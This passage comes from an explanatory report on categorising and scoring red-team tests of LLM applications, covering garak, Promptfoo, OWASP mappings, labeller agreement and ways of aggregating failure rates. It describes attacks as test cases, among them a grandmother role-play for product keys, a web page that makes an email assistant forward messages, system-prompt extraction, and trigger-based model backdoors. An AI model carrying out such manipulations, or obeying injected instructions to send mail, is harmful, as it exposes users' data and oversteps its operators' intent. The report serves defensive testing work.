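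The usual solution is to keep tests separate from categories. Each test has a permanent name that doesn't refer to any catalogue, and a description of what it does and what counts as a failure. Any number of category labels can be attached to that name as data. Whoever produces the report chooses how to group the results, and can regroup them later without rerunning the tests.

### Six tests and two mapping files

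In this invented example, a company runs six tests on a customer-service chatbot and an email assistant, 20 times each.

| Test | What it does | Technique | Failures out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | A user asks for a licence key that the chatbot can read in a database (example A) | Role play | 4 |
| t2 | A web page tells the email assistant to forward messages (example B) | Hidden text | 9 |
| t3 | A user asks for the system prompt | Role play | 7 |
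| t4 | A user asks for the descriptions of the chatbot's tools | Cipher | 3 |
| t5 | A user asks for a summary of a damaged file, and the assistant may retry without end | None | 2 |
| t6 | A user asks about a refund rule that doesn't exist, and the chatbot may invent one | None | 5 |

The company can group these results by technique straight away. Role play caused 11 failures in 40 attempts, hidden text 9 in 20 and the cipher 3 in 20, while ordinary requests caused 7 in 40. The total is 30 failures in 120 attempts.

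To group them by OWASP entry, the company writes one mapping file for each edition:

| Test | 2025 file | 2026 file |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | LLM01, LLM02 | LLM01, LLM02 |
| t2 | LLM01, LLM02, LLM06 | LLM01, LLM02, LLM03 |
| t3 | LLM01, LLM07 | LLM01, LLM08 |
| t4 | LLM01 | LLM01, LLM08 |
| t5 | LLM10 | LLM06 |
| t6 | LLM09 | LLM07 |

The reporting program takes each test in turn, looks up its labels in whichever file it has been given, and adds the test's failures and attempts to the total for each label. The program itself contains no OWASP numbers. Swapping the file gives these two reports:

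| Entry | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | LLM01: 23 of 80 | LLM01: 23 of 80 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM02: 13 of 40 | LLM02: 13 of 40 |
| Excessive Agency | LLM06: 9 of 20 | LLM03: 9 of 20 |
| System Prompt Leakage, later Hidden Context Exposure | LLM07: 7 of 20 | LLM08: 10 of 40 |
| Misinformation | LLM09: 5 of 20 | LLM07: 5 of 20 |
| Unbounded Consumption | LLM10: 2 of 20 | LLM06: 2 of 20 |

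Matched by name, excessive agency failures did not change between the 2025 and 2026 columns, although the count under the number LLM06 drops from 9 to 2. The 2025 column adds up to 59 and the 2026 column to 62, although there were only 30 failures, because three of the tests have more than one label in the 2025 file and four do in the 2026 file.

The hidden context row's failure rate, by contrast, fell from 35% to 25% because the 2026 entry also covers tool descriptions, which added t4, a test with a lower failure rate. If the company had produced the 2026 file by converting its 2025 labels automatically, t4 would have kept LLM01 and missed LLM08. Swapping mapping files takes seconds, but writing the 2026 file correctly required someone to read the new edition and compare it with what each test does.

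### Views in CWE

MITRE has organised CWE, its catalogue of software weaknesses, on the same principle for years. SQL injection is always CWE-89, and MITRE publishes views that arrange the same weaknesses for different readers. In the view for researchers, CWE-89 comes under a broader weakness in the way programs build database queries. In the view for software developers, it comes under data neutralisation issues, which are failures to make input safe before using it. Other views follow OWASP's Top 10 for web applications, which is separate from its newer list for language models. SQL injection comes under A1 in the 2017 view and A03 in the 2021 view.

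Each view has its own CWE number, and each link between a weakness and its broader category records which view the link belongs to. MITRE can therefore add a view for a new edition of OWASP's web list without changing the definition of CWE-89, and people with old reports can keep using the old view.

ZAP, a free scanner that looks for security flaws in web applications, works in much the same way. ZAP's *Alert Tags* lists one group of tags for the 2017 edition of the web list and another for 2021. A finding can have tags from both groups, so ZAP's developers didn't have to choose an edition for their users.

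### From probe to report in garak

The open-source tool garak, which NVIDIA maintains, applies the principle to language models. Version 0.18 has more than 190 probes. A probe sends prompts designed to make the system fail, and a detector checks each response for the failure. Probes and detectors are separate pieces of code, so several probes can share a detector.

One probe is very close to example A. Its name is grandma.Win10, and it asks for a Windows 10 product key by way of a story about a grandmother. The first half of the name is the module, a file of related probes, and the second half is the probe itself. In its current documentation, garak gives the probe seven tags:

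| Tag | Scheme it comes from |
|---|---|
| owasp:llm06 | OWASP's list for language model applications |
| avid-effect:security:S0300 | AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database |
| risk-cards:lmrc:providing_illegal_info | Language Model Risk Cards, a set of descriptions of harms |
| quality:Behavioral:ContentSafety:LegalGoodsServices | A scheme of quality categories |
| demon:Fictionalizing:Roleplaying:User_persona | The techniques of Inie and colleagues |
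| demon:Stratagems:Meta-prompting:Ask_for_examples | The techniques of Inie and colleagues |
| euai:robustness:adversarial | The EU's AI Act |

The "demon" tags are named after *Summon a Demon and Bind it*. A September 2024 listing, still used as an example in garak's configuration guide, shows grandma.Win10 with only the first four tags. The maintainers have since added three tags without renaming the probe, so a script that ran it in 2024 can still select it by the same name.

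A user meets the tags at two points, before and after the run:

1. The user chooses the tests. The option `--spec tag:owasp:llm01` selects every probe that has a tag beginning with those characters. A shorter prefix selects more, so `tag:demon:Fictionalizing` would select all the fictional techniques. Users can also name probes directly, or exclude some with a minus sign.
2. garak sends each prompt to the system, five times by default, and the detectors score the responses. It writes every attempt to a log, with the probe's name.
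3. The user chooses the grouping. The option `--taxonomy owasp` arranges the web-page version of the report by OWASP entry, then by probe, then by detector, while `--taxonomy avid-effect` uses AVID's categories. Without the option, the report groups probes by module.

The user normally sets the taxonomy when starting the run. According to garak's *Reporting*, a separate command builds the web page from the log, so a team can switch to another taxonomy later without attacking the model again.

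Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, point out that the choice of taxonomy changes the top-level results and where the failures are concentrated. They advise choosing a taxonomy that suits the system under test. A vendor could instead pick the one that makes its product look best, so a customer should ask for the log as well as the finished report.

The labels can also be exported from the tool. With the `--report` option, garak turns a log into reports for AVID. AVID's *Database* distinguishes a report, which describes one concrete occurrence with evidence, from a vulnerability, which is a recurring failure mode. A garak scan produces reports, and someone still has to judge whether the failure recurs. AVID's records can also include categories from other schemes, including MITRE ATLAS.

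A probe can have two tags even within AVID's scheme. AVID's *garak* describes a probe that tries to make a model reproduce EICAR, a harmless file used to test antivirus software. Its tags correspond to Information Leak and Adversarial Example. The first describes the model's output and the second describes its input, so anyone who adds up failures across AVID categories will count this probe's failures twice.

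### One technique, many behaviours

Tags let a user regroup finished tests, but they don't help much with writing new ones. A team testing 10 techniques against 50 behaviours has to write 500 tests if it writes one for each combination. If the software can combine techniques and behaviours that were written separately, the team only has to write 60 pieces.

garak's *Writing a Probe* asks contributors to work towards this by naming modules after the technique and keeping the goal out of the name. For a probe that swaps characters in order to get violent content, the maintainers would prefer the name swap.Character to violence.Violence. They remark that the second would almost be a good name for a detector.

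Garak keeps a separate list of behaviours in a data file. Each entry has a code that starts with a letter for one of four branches: C for chat, T for tasks, M for meta and S for safety. Three digits then give a category, and an optional suffix gives a specific behaviour. For example, S005 is toxicity and S005hate is the use of hate speech. The list also covers behaviours other than producing harmful content, such as disregarding the system prompt (T009ignore).

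An ordinary probe such as grandma.Win10 has one behaviour, which its author fixed in advance. A newer type, the intent probe, takes its behaviours from the list. The grandmother story has an intent probe as well, and a scan with it goes like this:

1. The user selects the probe and a code, say S003, the category for illegal behaviour.
2. garak checks the code against the list and expands it into the five specific behaviours under S003, one of which is giving out product keys.
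3. Each behaviour comes with a short instruction. The probe wraps the instruction in many versions of the grandmother story, varying the character and what she used to do.
4. garak labels every attempt with the code of the behaviour it is testing.
5. A second data file lists the detectors for each behaviour, and garak applies them to the responses.

If the user selects no behaviour, garak uses the whole safety branch. A probe's author can block behaviours that the technique should never be used for. The maintainers add a behaviour by editing the data files and add a technique by writing one new probe.

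This type of scan needs a comparison with plain requests. If a model gives product keys to anyone who asks, getting them with a story about a grandmother doesn't show that the technique works. garak's maintainers therefore want to test what a model does without any attack, which they call its observed policy. They don't yet have tests for every behaviour on the list, and in July 2026 they still described this part of garak as experimental and incomplete.

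### garak's table of techniques and intents

The summary at the end of a garak log contains a table of techniques against behaviours, like the grids of Samvelyan and Iyer and their colleagues. Each cell gives the number of responses that garak evaluated, the number that passed and the number that the detectors couldn't score. The last number helps a reader tell a model that resisted from one that never gave a usable answer.

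The table takes its techniques only from the demon tags, whatever the user chose with `--taxonomy`. A team that prefers the families of Giarrusso and colleagues can't use them as rows, even if it adds tags for them. A probe without a demon tag has no row. Example B has no natural place in the table either, because Inie and colleagues have no heading for instructions that arrive through a web page.

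The intent version of the grandmother probe has two demon tags, one for role play and one for asking for examples, so its results should appear in both rows. A reader might conclude that two techniques worked when there was only one set of prompts. The success counts from Sapienza had the same problem.

The table also seems to omit most of garak's test results, even when a team runs all the active probes, because it draws on counts that garak records only for intent probes. It leaves out results from ordinary probes such as grandma.Win10, although that probe has both a technique tag and a behaviour code.

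### Plugins, strategies and frameworks in Promptfoo

Promptfoo, the company whose database Iyer and colleagues used, makes a testing tool that has a similar division but uses different names. Promptfoo's *Architecture* describes a plugin as generating hostile inputs for one type of vulnerability, such as hate speech or the exposure of personal data. It describes a strategy as a pattern for delivering those inputs, such as an encoding or an escalating conversation. The tool combines the two when it prepares a run. Something like example A could come from combining the plugin for intellectual property violations with a strategy based on known jailbreaks.

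By default, Promptfoo applies every strategy to the output of every plugin, so it separates technique from intent across its whole collection, whereas garak does so only for its intent probes. Promptfoo users can restrict a strategy to certain plugins or layer several strategies to test a combination.

The division between plugins and strategies is not clean. The plugins in Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* include techniques such as indirect prompt injection, hiding instructions as invisible characters, and tampering with the chat history. This may be because a strategy rewrites an existing message, while an indirect injection has to enter through a different part of the input. Still, a report arranged by plugin will list hate speech beside indirect prompt injection as if they were the same kind of thing.

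Promptfoo uses outside catalogues to choose tests and to report results. Before a run, a preset such as owasp:llm or mitre:atlas selects the plugins that the company has mapped to that catalogue. Afterwards, a setting called frameworks controls which catalogues appear in the report. If the user leaves it out, the report includes every catalogue that Promptfoo supports, among them the GDPR and ISO 42001. The setting doesn't change the tests or their results.

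The ATLAS preset handles MITRE's renaming of the tactic ML Attack Staging to AI Attack Staging well because only the name changed. According to Promptfoo's *MITRE ATLAS*, the tool still accepts the old name in old configuration files but recommends the new one.

Promptfoo also lists all 16 ATLAS tactics and marks AI Model Access as having no direct checks. This is better than leaving the tactic out, because a reader would probably not notice a missing row.

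Some of the mappings are loose, however. Under Resource Development, Promptfoo tests whether a model will help with cybercrime, illegal drugs and weapons. In ATLAS, that tactic concerns the attacker's own preparations. A chatbot that refuses to discuss drugs would do well under this heading, but the result is almost no evidence of whether an attacker could prepare an attack on the chatbot. Attaching labels as data makes a mapping like this one easy to correct but doesn't ensure that it is accurate.

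### Which edition a tag refers to

A bare OWASP number doesn't show its edition, and the three tools for language models differ in how they handle this:

| Tool | Example of a label | Edition |
|---|---|---|
| garak | owasp:llm06 | 2023, judging by the tests that carry it |
| Promptfoo | owasp:llm:06 | Not given in the configuration guide |
| Giskard | owasp:llm-top-10-2025:LLM01 | 2025, named in the label |

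The label in the table comes from *What the Scan Looks For*, by Giskard, a company that makes testing software for AI agents. The label will still be correct long after the 2025 edition is out of use, but Giskard will need to add a second label to any test it wants to report under the 2026 list.

The tags on garak's probes show which edition the maintainers used. The product-key probe has the tag llm06, which fits Sensitive Information Disclosure in the 2023 list but not Excessive Agency (2025) or Unbounded Consumption (2026). The probe already had this tag in September 2024, two months before the 2025 edition came out, so the tag must refer to the 2023 list. Other probes' tags also fit that list. The SQL-injection probes have llm02 and llm06, and in 2023 LLM02 was Insecure Output Handling, a natural label for a model that produces hostile database commands. A probe for invented software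 packages has llm09 and llm02, which in 2023 meant Overreliance and Insecure Output Handling.

If someone wants tests for excessive agency, looks up its number in the 2025 OWASP list and runs `--spec tag:owasp:llm06`, garak will instead try to extract product keys and elicit hostile database commands. A report that uses `--taxonomy owasp` has the same problem, because an auditor with the 2026 list could read the product-key failures as a sign of runaway costs.

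Promptfoo's users can tell which edition of the list the mapping follows by checking which plugins the preset for LLM06 selects. Plugins that look for personal data indicate the 2023 edition, a plugin for excessive agency indicates 2025, and one that tries to exhaust a reasoning model's computing budget indicates 2026.

Updating garak takes more than replacing its behaviour list, which is a separate data file, because each probe's tags are part of its code and users aren't meant to change them through configuration. A company that wants a 2026 report now could write its own mapping file, with one line for each probe, and regroup the log by probe name as in the six-test example. The SQL-injection probes would be easier to map than most, because they also have the tag cwe:89, and that number won't change.

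### Categories that stay in the code

garak's modules are a classification too, and the default report uses them. In its introduction for users, garak describes modules as groups of probes for the same kind of weakness, whereas the guide for contributors asks for names based on technique. The collection contains both. The module called encoding has a technique for a name, while malwaregen and packagehallucination refer to what the model produces. Since a probe belongs to one module only, this grouping has the drawback of the folders in the first example, and a default report can show a technique next to a harm.

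Even in the grandma module, whose name follows the contributors' rule, four of the five probes are named after what they try to get: Slurs, Substances, Win10 and Win11. Renaming them would break people's scripts, so the old names will probably stay. This does little harm as long as nobody treats the names as categories.

Labels also need upkeep, and a missing label is harder to notice than a wrong one. Three of the five grandma probes have no OWASP tag, and none of the five has llm01, though OWASP has counted jailbreaks as prompt injection since its first list. A team that runs `--spec tag:owasp:llm01` will skip the whole module and may believe it has covered that entry. Grouping by tag can make missing labels visible, as in Giskard, which puts tests without a relevant tag in an unnamed group. However, a category with no tests looks the same there as one in which every test passed.

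The behaviour codes in garak are newer than the tags but already slightly inconsistent. The documentation for intent scans spells the product key code both as S003productkeys and as S003productkey. The Windows 10 probe uses a third code, S003productkeyswin10, which contains digits where the published format allows only letters and isn't among the five behaviours listed under S003. A program that matched codes exactly would count the three codes as different behaviours.

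A program can check that every test has at least one label from each scheme, that every label exists in the edition named in the file, and that every category has either a test or a note that nobody has tested it. It can't determine whether a label suits the test, so a person has to check that by reading the descriptions.

Some labels can't be settled in advance because they depend on the application. ZAP has tags for HIPAA, the US law on health records, and for the payment card industry's security standard, but its developers warn that these tags may not be relevant because the scanner can't tell whether a system holds such data. In the six-test example, t1 has the label LLM02 because the chatbot can read real licence keys. If the company disconnects the database and the chatbot starts inventing keys, t1 will still fail and the mapping file will still label the failure as a disclosure of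 sensitive information. To avoid this, the company can treat the file's labels as defaults and let whoever reviews a failure replace them, with the reason recorded next to the result.

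## How far can category labels and category scores be trusted?

A line in a report such as "Prompt Injection: 23 of 80" depends on the test results, on which tests are put in the category, and on how their results are combined. Either of the last two choices can make the line misleading even if every test ran perfectly. Several research teams have measured how often people and models agree on labels. The six tests on the chatbot and email assistant show how much the method of combining results matters.

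### Agreement and chance

An obvious check on a label is to have two people assign it separately and count how often they agree. The raw percentage flatters them, because two people who labelled at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa (κ), which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (P − E) / (1 − E)

P is the share of items on which the two people agreed. E is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses the label. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

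In this invented example, two testers read the same 50 findings and decide whether each of two OWASP entries applies:

| | Prompt Injection | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Both testers apply the label | 20 | 1 |
| Only the first applies it | 5 | 3 |
| Only the second applies it | 5 | 2 |
| Neither applies it | 20 | 44 |
| Raw agreement (P) | 80% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance (E) | 50% | 87% |
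| κ | 0.60 | 0.23 |

Each tester applied the Prompt Injection label to 25 of the 50 findings. At random, both would have applied it to a quarter of the findings and neither to another quarter, so the agreement expected by chance, E, is 0.5. They agreed on 80% of findings, which gives κ = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. They used the other label only 4 and 3 times, so they would agree on most findings by chance (E = 0.08 × 0.06 + 0.92 × 0.94 ≈ 0.87). Their 90% agreement on that label therefore gives a κ of only 0.23.

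Statisticians call this the prevalence paradox, and some think κ is too low for rare labels. Here the low figure seems fair, because the testers agreed on only one of the six findings that either of them put in the category. Gwet's AC1 assumes much less chance agreement when a label is rare and would give the same testers a score close to 0.9, so readers need to know which statistic they are looking at.

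### How well people agree

The highest agreement figure, a κ of 0.89, comes from Onitiju and Vakilinia (2026), *Security Assessment and Mitigation Strategies for Large Language Models*. They collected jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord, GitHub and similar places, and each sorted the prompts into six categories: role impersonation, logic subversion, obfuscation, privilege escalation, social engineering and data exfiltration.

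There were only six categories, and the two people who applied them had devised them by studying the same collection. A prompt that invokes a false emergency to extract private data fits two categories, because data exfiltration describes what the attacker wants, while most of the others describe how the attack works. The two labellers presumably shared an understanding of where such prompts go, so someone with only the written definitions might apply the categories less reliably.

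In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) tested OWASP's categories on 100 GitHub security advisories, which are public notices of flaws in open-source software. Two of the researchers independently gave each advisory one or more labels from the 2025 list. Their agreement was 0.76 measured by κ and 0.95 measured by AC1. The scores probably differ because most of the ten categories don't apply to a given advisory, so the two researchers often agreed by leaving a label off.

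For ATLAS, the best guide is research on ATT&CK, the catalogue it is modelled on. In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026), two people labelled sentences from reports on cyberattacks with ATT&CK techniques, leaving out the sub-techniques. Even after they relabelled 981 sentences on which agreement was low, the mean κ over 114 techniques was 0.68, and 49 techniques fell short of the target of 0.7. ATLAS also has many narrow techniques, so similar results would not be surprising.

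*CTI2TTP* (2026), another study of ATT&CK labels, reports a κ of 0.76 for its own benchmark, without any relabelling first. Its figure for a second dataset covers only the cases hard enough to need a further decision, so even this study's two figures measure different things.

### Do finer categories cost agreement?

These figures don't show whether a short list is easier to apply than a long one. The studies differ in the number of categories, but also in what people labelled (prompts, advisories or sentences), whether an item could have several labels, how well the labellers knew the scheme, and whether they had already discussed their disagreements. A fair comparison would have the same people label the same items at several levels of detail.

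Iyer and colleagues provide one. Two experts placed 115 of the attacks from their survey of research papers in the taxonomy, whose 507 leaves each belong to one cell of the grid of targets and techniques. The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.6 reclassify 200 attacks that Gemini 3.1 Pro had already classified. The share of attacks on which each pair agreed was:

| | 4 targets | 24 cells | 507 leaves |
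|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, 115 attacks | 93.9% | 86.1% | 70.4% |
| Two models, 200 attacks | 94.5% | 80.5% | 63.0% |

Some of this pattern is automatic. Any two people who choose the same leaf have also chosen the same cell, so merging leaves into cells can't lower raw agreement. But raw agreement could have stayed the same, and κ could have fallen. Instead, κ for the two people rose from 0.70 for leaves to 0.84 for cells, so the finer categories reduced agreement here.

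The disagreements about leaves were often minor. In 29 of the 34 cases, one expert accepted the leaf Gemini had proposed and the other wanted a more specific one from the same branch. In more than half of the 34, the experts agreed on the cell. However, both were reviewing a suggested label, which may have drawn them towards the same answer.

Target labels were also more stable than technique labels. When the two models chose different cells, they still agreed on the target in 28 of 39 cases. They most often confused obfuscation with persuasion or with instructional attacks. Intent may not be easier to judge than technique in general, since the grid has only four targets and most attacks aim at the same one.

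Labels also become less reliable when an attack fits more than one category. The experts' disagreements about cells were concentrated in information disclosure (6 of 15 attacks) and service disruption (4 of 15). One disputed attack makes a model repeat text until it reveals its training data. It can count as obfuscation, based on the technique, or as information disclosure, based on the result. Adding or removing categories would not help unless the instructions said which of these to label. After Iyer and colleagues applied their written rules to the disputed cases, agreement on cells rose to 89.6%.

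### Can a model assign the labels?

A company with thousands of findings will want a model to label them. Giarrusso and colleagues had GPT-5 label 91 of the successful conversations from Sapienza University, with and without their taxonomy in its instructions. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so current models may do better.

GPT-5 first read the user's messages and judged whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. It recognised 60 of the 91 attempts (65.9%) without the taxonomy and 71 (78.0%) with it. The taxonomy helped in 13 cases and hurt in 2. But every conversation in the test was a jailbreak, so always answering "jailbreak" would have scored 100%. The test can't show whether the taxonomy also made GPT-5 wrongly flag innocent users more often.

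They then asked GPT-5 which techniques had been likely to make the model comply. The measure was recall, the share of the human labels that GPT-5 also gave:

| Level of the taxonomy | Without the taxonomy | With the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Broad families | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Techniques | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Narrowest variants | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Even when given the definitions, GPT-5 gave only about a quarter of the family labels that human labellers had assigned. Part of the shortfall may be because the labellers marked the techniques a conversation contained, while GPT-5 was asked to pick those likely to succeed, so it could reasonably leave some out. Still, a model that recognises most attacks cannot necessarily sort them into families.

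*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) examines the labelling behind OWASP's incident counts. Three models read each incident and chose one of 20 candidate categories or none. People checked a sample to estimate precision, the share of incidents with a given label that really belong there. Precision was 93% for Prompt Injection and Supply Chain, but 31% for Hidden Context Exposure and 13% for Vector and Embedding Weaknesses.

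The weak categories are close in meaning to others. The models confused vector weaknesses with data poisoning. They also confused hidden context exposure with prompt injection, since an attacker may extract the hidden text to write a better injection. A fake political video could fit three of the 20 candidate categories (misinformation, deliberate misuse of AI and an attack through images), so even careful labelling can't give it a single correct one.

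One reviewer also labelled 1,200 incidents, first without seeing the models' answers and then with them. The blind labels differed from the models' consensus in 75% of cases and the final labels in 46% (553), so the reviewer switched to the models' answer in roughly 350 cases. Those answers may have drawn attention to something the reviewer had missed, or may simply have been persuasive. Lambros and Wilson attribute the high disagreement to ambiguous categories, but with only one reviewer they can't rule out that it came from that person's labelling habits.

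These errors affect the incident counts that OWASP compared with its vote. Lambros and Wilson corrected the counts for the errors they measured, and found a κ of 0.20 between the ranking of risks by vote and the ranking by incidents. The plausible range ran from −0.16 to 0.57, so they can't rule out that the two rankings agree only by chance.

### Three ways to combine the same results

Even if every label is right, the company with six tests still has to turn the results into one figure per category, and it has at least three ways to do so. It can pool the attempts and divide total failures by total attempts, average the tests' failure rates, or report the worst test's result.

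With 20 attempts per test, pooling and averaging give the same figure. They separate as soon as one test runs more often than the others. Asking for tool descriptions in cipher (t4) is cheap, so the company might run it 200 times. If it still fails 15% of the time, the 2026 report becomes:

| Entry | Tests | Pooled | Average | Worst test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive Agency | t2 | 45% | 45% | 45% |
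| Sensitive Information Disclosure | t1, t2 | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45% |
| Prompt Injection | t1, t2, t3, t4 | 19.2% | 28.8% | 45% |
| Hidden Context Exposure | t3, t4 | 16.8% | 25% | 35% |
| Misinformation | t6 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Unbounded Consumption | t5 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Misinformation is the third-worst category if the company pools the results of each category's tests, but Prompt Injection is worse than Misinformation if the company averages the test scores instead. If it ranks categories by their worst test, Prompt Injection ties for worst and Misinformation drops to fifth-worst.

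Pooling all attempts gives the system's failure rate over the whole exercise, so the result depends on which tests the team ran most. Averaging the rates for each test weights the tests equally, but a team can lower the average by adding easy ones. The highest failure rate on any single test is closest to what an attacker could achieve, because an attacker will use whatever works best. That rate can't fall as the team adds tests, and it may rest on very little evidence. For example, 9 failures in 20 attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 66%.

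Test tools have this choice built in. The *groups and benchmarks* documentation for lm-evaluation-harness, a general tool for testing language models, describes pooling as the default and equal weights as an option. garak pools the counts in its table of techniques and behaviours. It counts each pairing of a response with a detector as a separate evaluation, so a response that two detectors check counts twice.

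OWASP's own ranking also depends on the method. Lambros and Wilson found that Sensitive Information Disclosure came first when they combined the vote and the incidents by position, as in the simple average of positions for the 2026 list, but Prompt Injection came first when they combined the underlying scores. They therefore treat the two as joint leaders.

### One flaw in several categories

The three scores of 45% in the last column all come from the same test, t2, in which a web page makes the email assistant forward messages. A manager could mistake them for three serious problems and set up three projects. If the company instead removes the assistant's permission to send mail and t2 stops failing, the average drops to 0% for Excessive Agency, 10% for Sensitive Information Disclosure and 17.5% for Prompt Injection.

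Averaging the category rates into a single score gives extra weight to a test that counts towards several categories. In the original results, the failure rate over all attempts was 25%, but the average of the six category rates was 27.7%, because t2 counts towards three of them. A company that attached fewer labels to its worst test would get a better score with the same software.

### Repeated attempts

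A failure rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. garak reports a figure called hit@k, the share of prompts that would break through at least once in k attempts. If a test has n attempts and c failures, the calculation is:

hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random contain no failure. For t5, which failed twice in 20 attempts, hit@5 is 1 − 8,568 / 15,504, or about 45%. For the web page attack in t2, hit@k rises from 45% with one attempt to 97% with five.

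Allowing more attempts can change the ranking of categories as well as raise their scores. Hidden Context Exposure and Misinformation tie at 25% on one attempt, but on five attempts they average 76% and 81% respectively. They separate because extra attempts add less to a test that already fails often, and one of the two Hidden Context Exposure tests already fails often. At hit@20 every test in the example scores 100%, since each failed at least once, so the ranking disappears.

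Two categories with the same failure rate per attempt can also differ greatly in how many of their prompts fail when attempts are repeated. If five prompts each fail once in five attempts, the failure rate is 20%, and hit@5, the share of prompts that fail at least once in five attempts, is 100%. If one prompt fails every time and the other four never fail, both figures are 20%.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how unequal numbers of attempts can distort published comparisons. In one earlier study, researchers reported that their own method succeeded on 89% of requests and a rival, GCG, on 31%. Their method generated 392 responses per request and selected the most promising, while GCG generated only one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt would have about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

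The researchers also sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a small Llama 2 model, repeating each one 50 times at a very random setting. They found that 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in an earlier comparison had scored 88% on the same model, also with about 50 attempts. The two studies judged success slightly differently, so the gap is only approximate. Even so, a score listed under "technique" may mostly reflect the number of attempts.

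### When the number changes and the model does not

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that a measured rate depends on the model, the procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling. Changing any of the last four can change the rate even if the model stays the same. A new catalogue edition is one such change. The 2026 edition lowered the company's rate for hidden context by adding t4, but the worst-test score stayed at 35%, because adding a test can't lower a maximum.

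Errors by the program that judges the responses have a similar effect. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected score as:

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

α is the true failure rate, TPR is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags. If a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good responses, a category with a true rate of 2% will appear to have 6.7%. Categories usually have different judges, so one may look worse than another only because its judge is stricter.

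garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes how the maintainers test detectors on responses whose correct labels they know. The tool uses these measurements to widen the margins of error around its results. If it has none for a detector, it assumes that the detector is perfect. It calculates margins only for samples of at least 30, so a test with 20 attempts would have none.

For each pairing of probe and detector, garak grades the pass rate from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and also grades the result relative to other recently tested models. Garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* explains that it keeps the lower of the two grades, which stops a good average from hiding a failure. A model's grade could therefore fall because its competitors improved and the maintainers updated the comparison group. Garak can also reduce a whole run to one number, but according to garak, this number loses information,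 changes with the configuration and is hard to compare.

A score of zero failures needs the most care. If the company repairs the email assistant and t2 then passes 20 times out of 20, the true failure rate could still be 5%, since a system that fails 5% of the time passes 20 attempts in a row about 36% of the time. Kaur calculates that a clean result on 458 prompts would shift the odds tenfold towards a harm rate of 0.5% rather than 1%. A clean result on 520 prompts would barely shift the odds between rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. The calculation assumes roughly independent trials, so repeating one prompt 458 times would not provide the same evidence.

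### Categories that prompts cannot score

Supply Chain was one of the two entries that models labelled most reliably in the incident data, but a tester can't score it by sending prompts. It accounted for 44 of the 100 advisories that Shifat and colleagues labelled, more than twice as many as any other entry. A database of flaws in published packages is bound to contain many supply chain problems, but a prompt-based test would still miss a large share of these advisories.

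One advisory they cite concerns vLLM, a program that runs language models. It loaded stored data unsafely, a kind of flaw that can let an attacker run code. The installed copy either has the flaw or doesn't, so there is no failure rate to calculate, and the model could give the same answers in both cases. Testers instead check an inventory of the application's packages, models and datasets against known flaws. The result might be "2 of 140 components affected", which can't sensibly be ranked against a 45% failure rate.

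A tampered model is even harder to find, because someone may have trained it to misbehave only when the input contains a secret phrase. Ordinary prompts would almost certainly miss the phrase, so a failure rate of zero would be poor evidence that nobody had tampered with the model. The Data and Model Poisoning category also has this problem.

Prompts can trigger Unbounded Consumption, but the answers don't show the damage, as with the OverThink attack. Iyer and colleagues cite ThinkTrap, an attack that made language-model services up to 100 times slower and cut their capacity to 1% with five requests a minute. In the company's results, t5 counts how often the assistant kept retrying, so a loop that wasted five cents counts the same as one that wasted 5,000 dollars.

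For Excessive Agency, the 45% failure rate for t2 measures how often a hostile page succeeded in using the assistant's permission to send mail, not whether the assistant needs that permission. If the company installed a filter that caught most hostile pages, the rate might fall to 5%, but the assistant would still have a permission it doesn't need. A developer could find that fault by reading the list of permissions, without sending any prompts.
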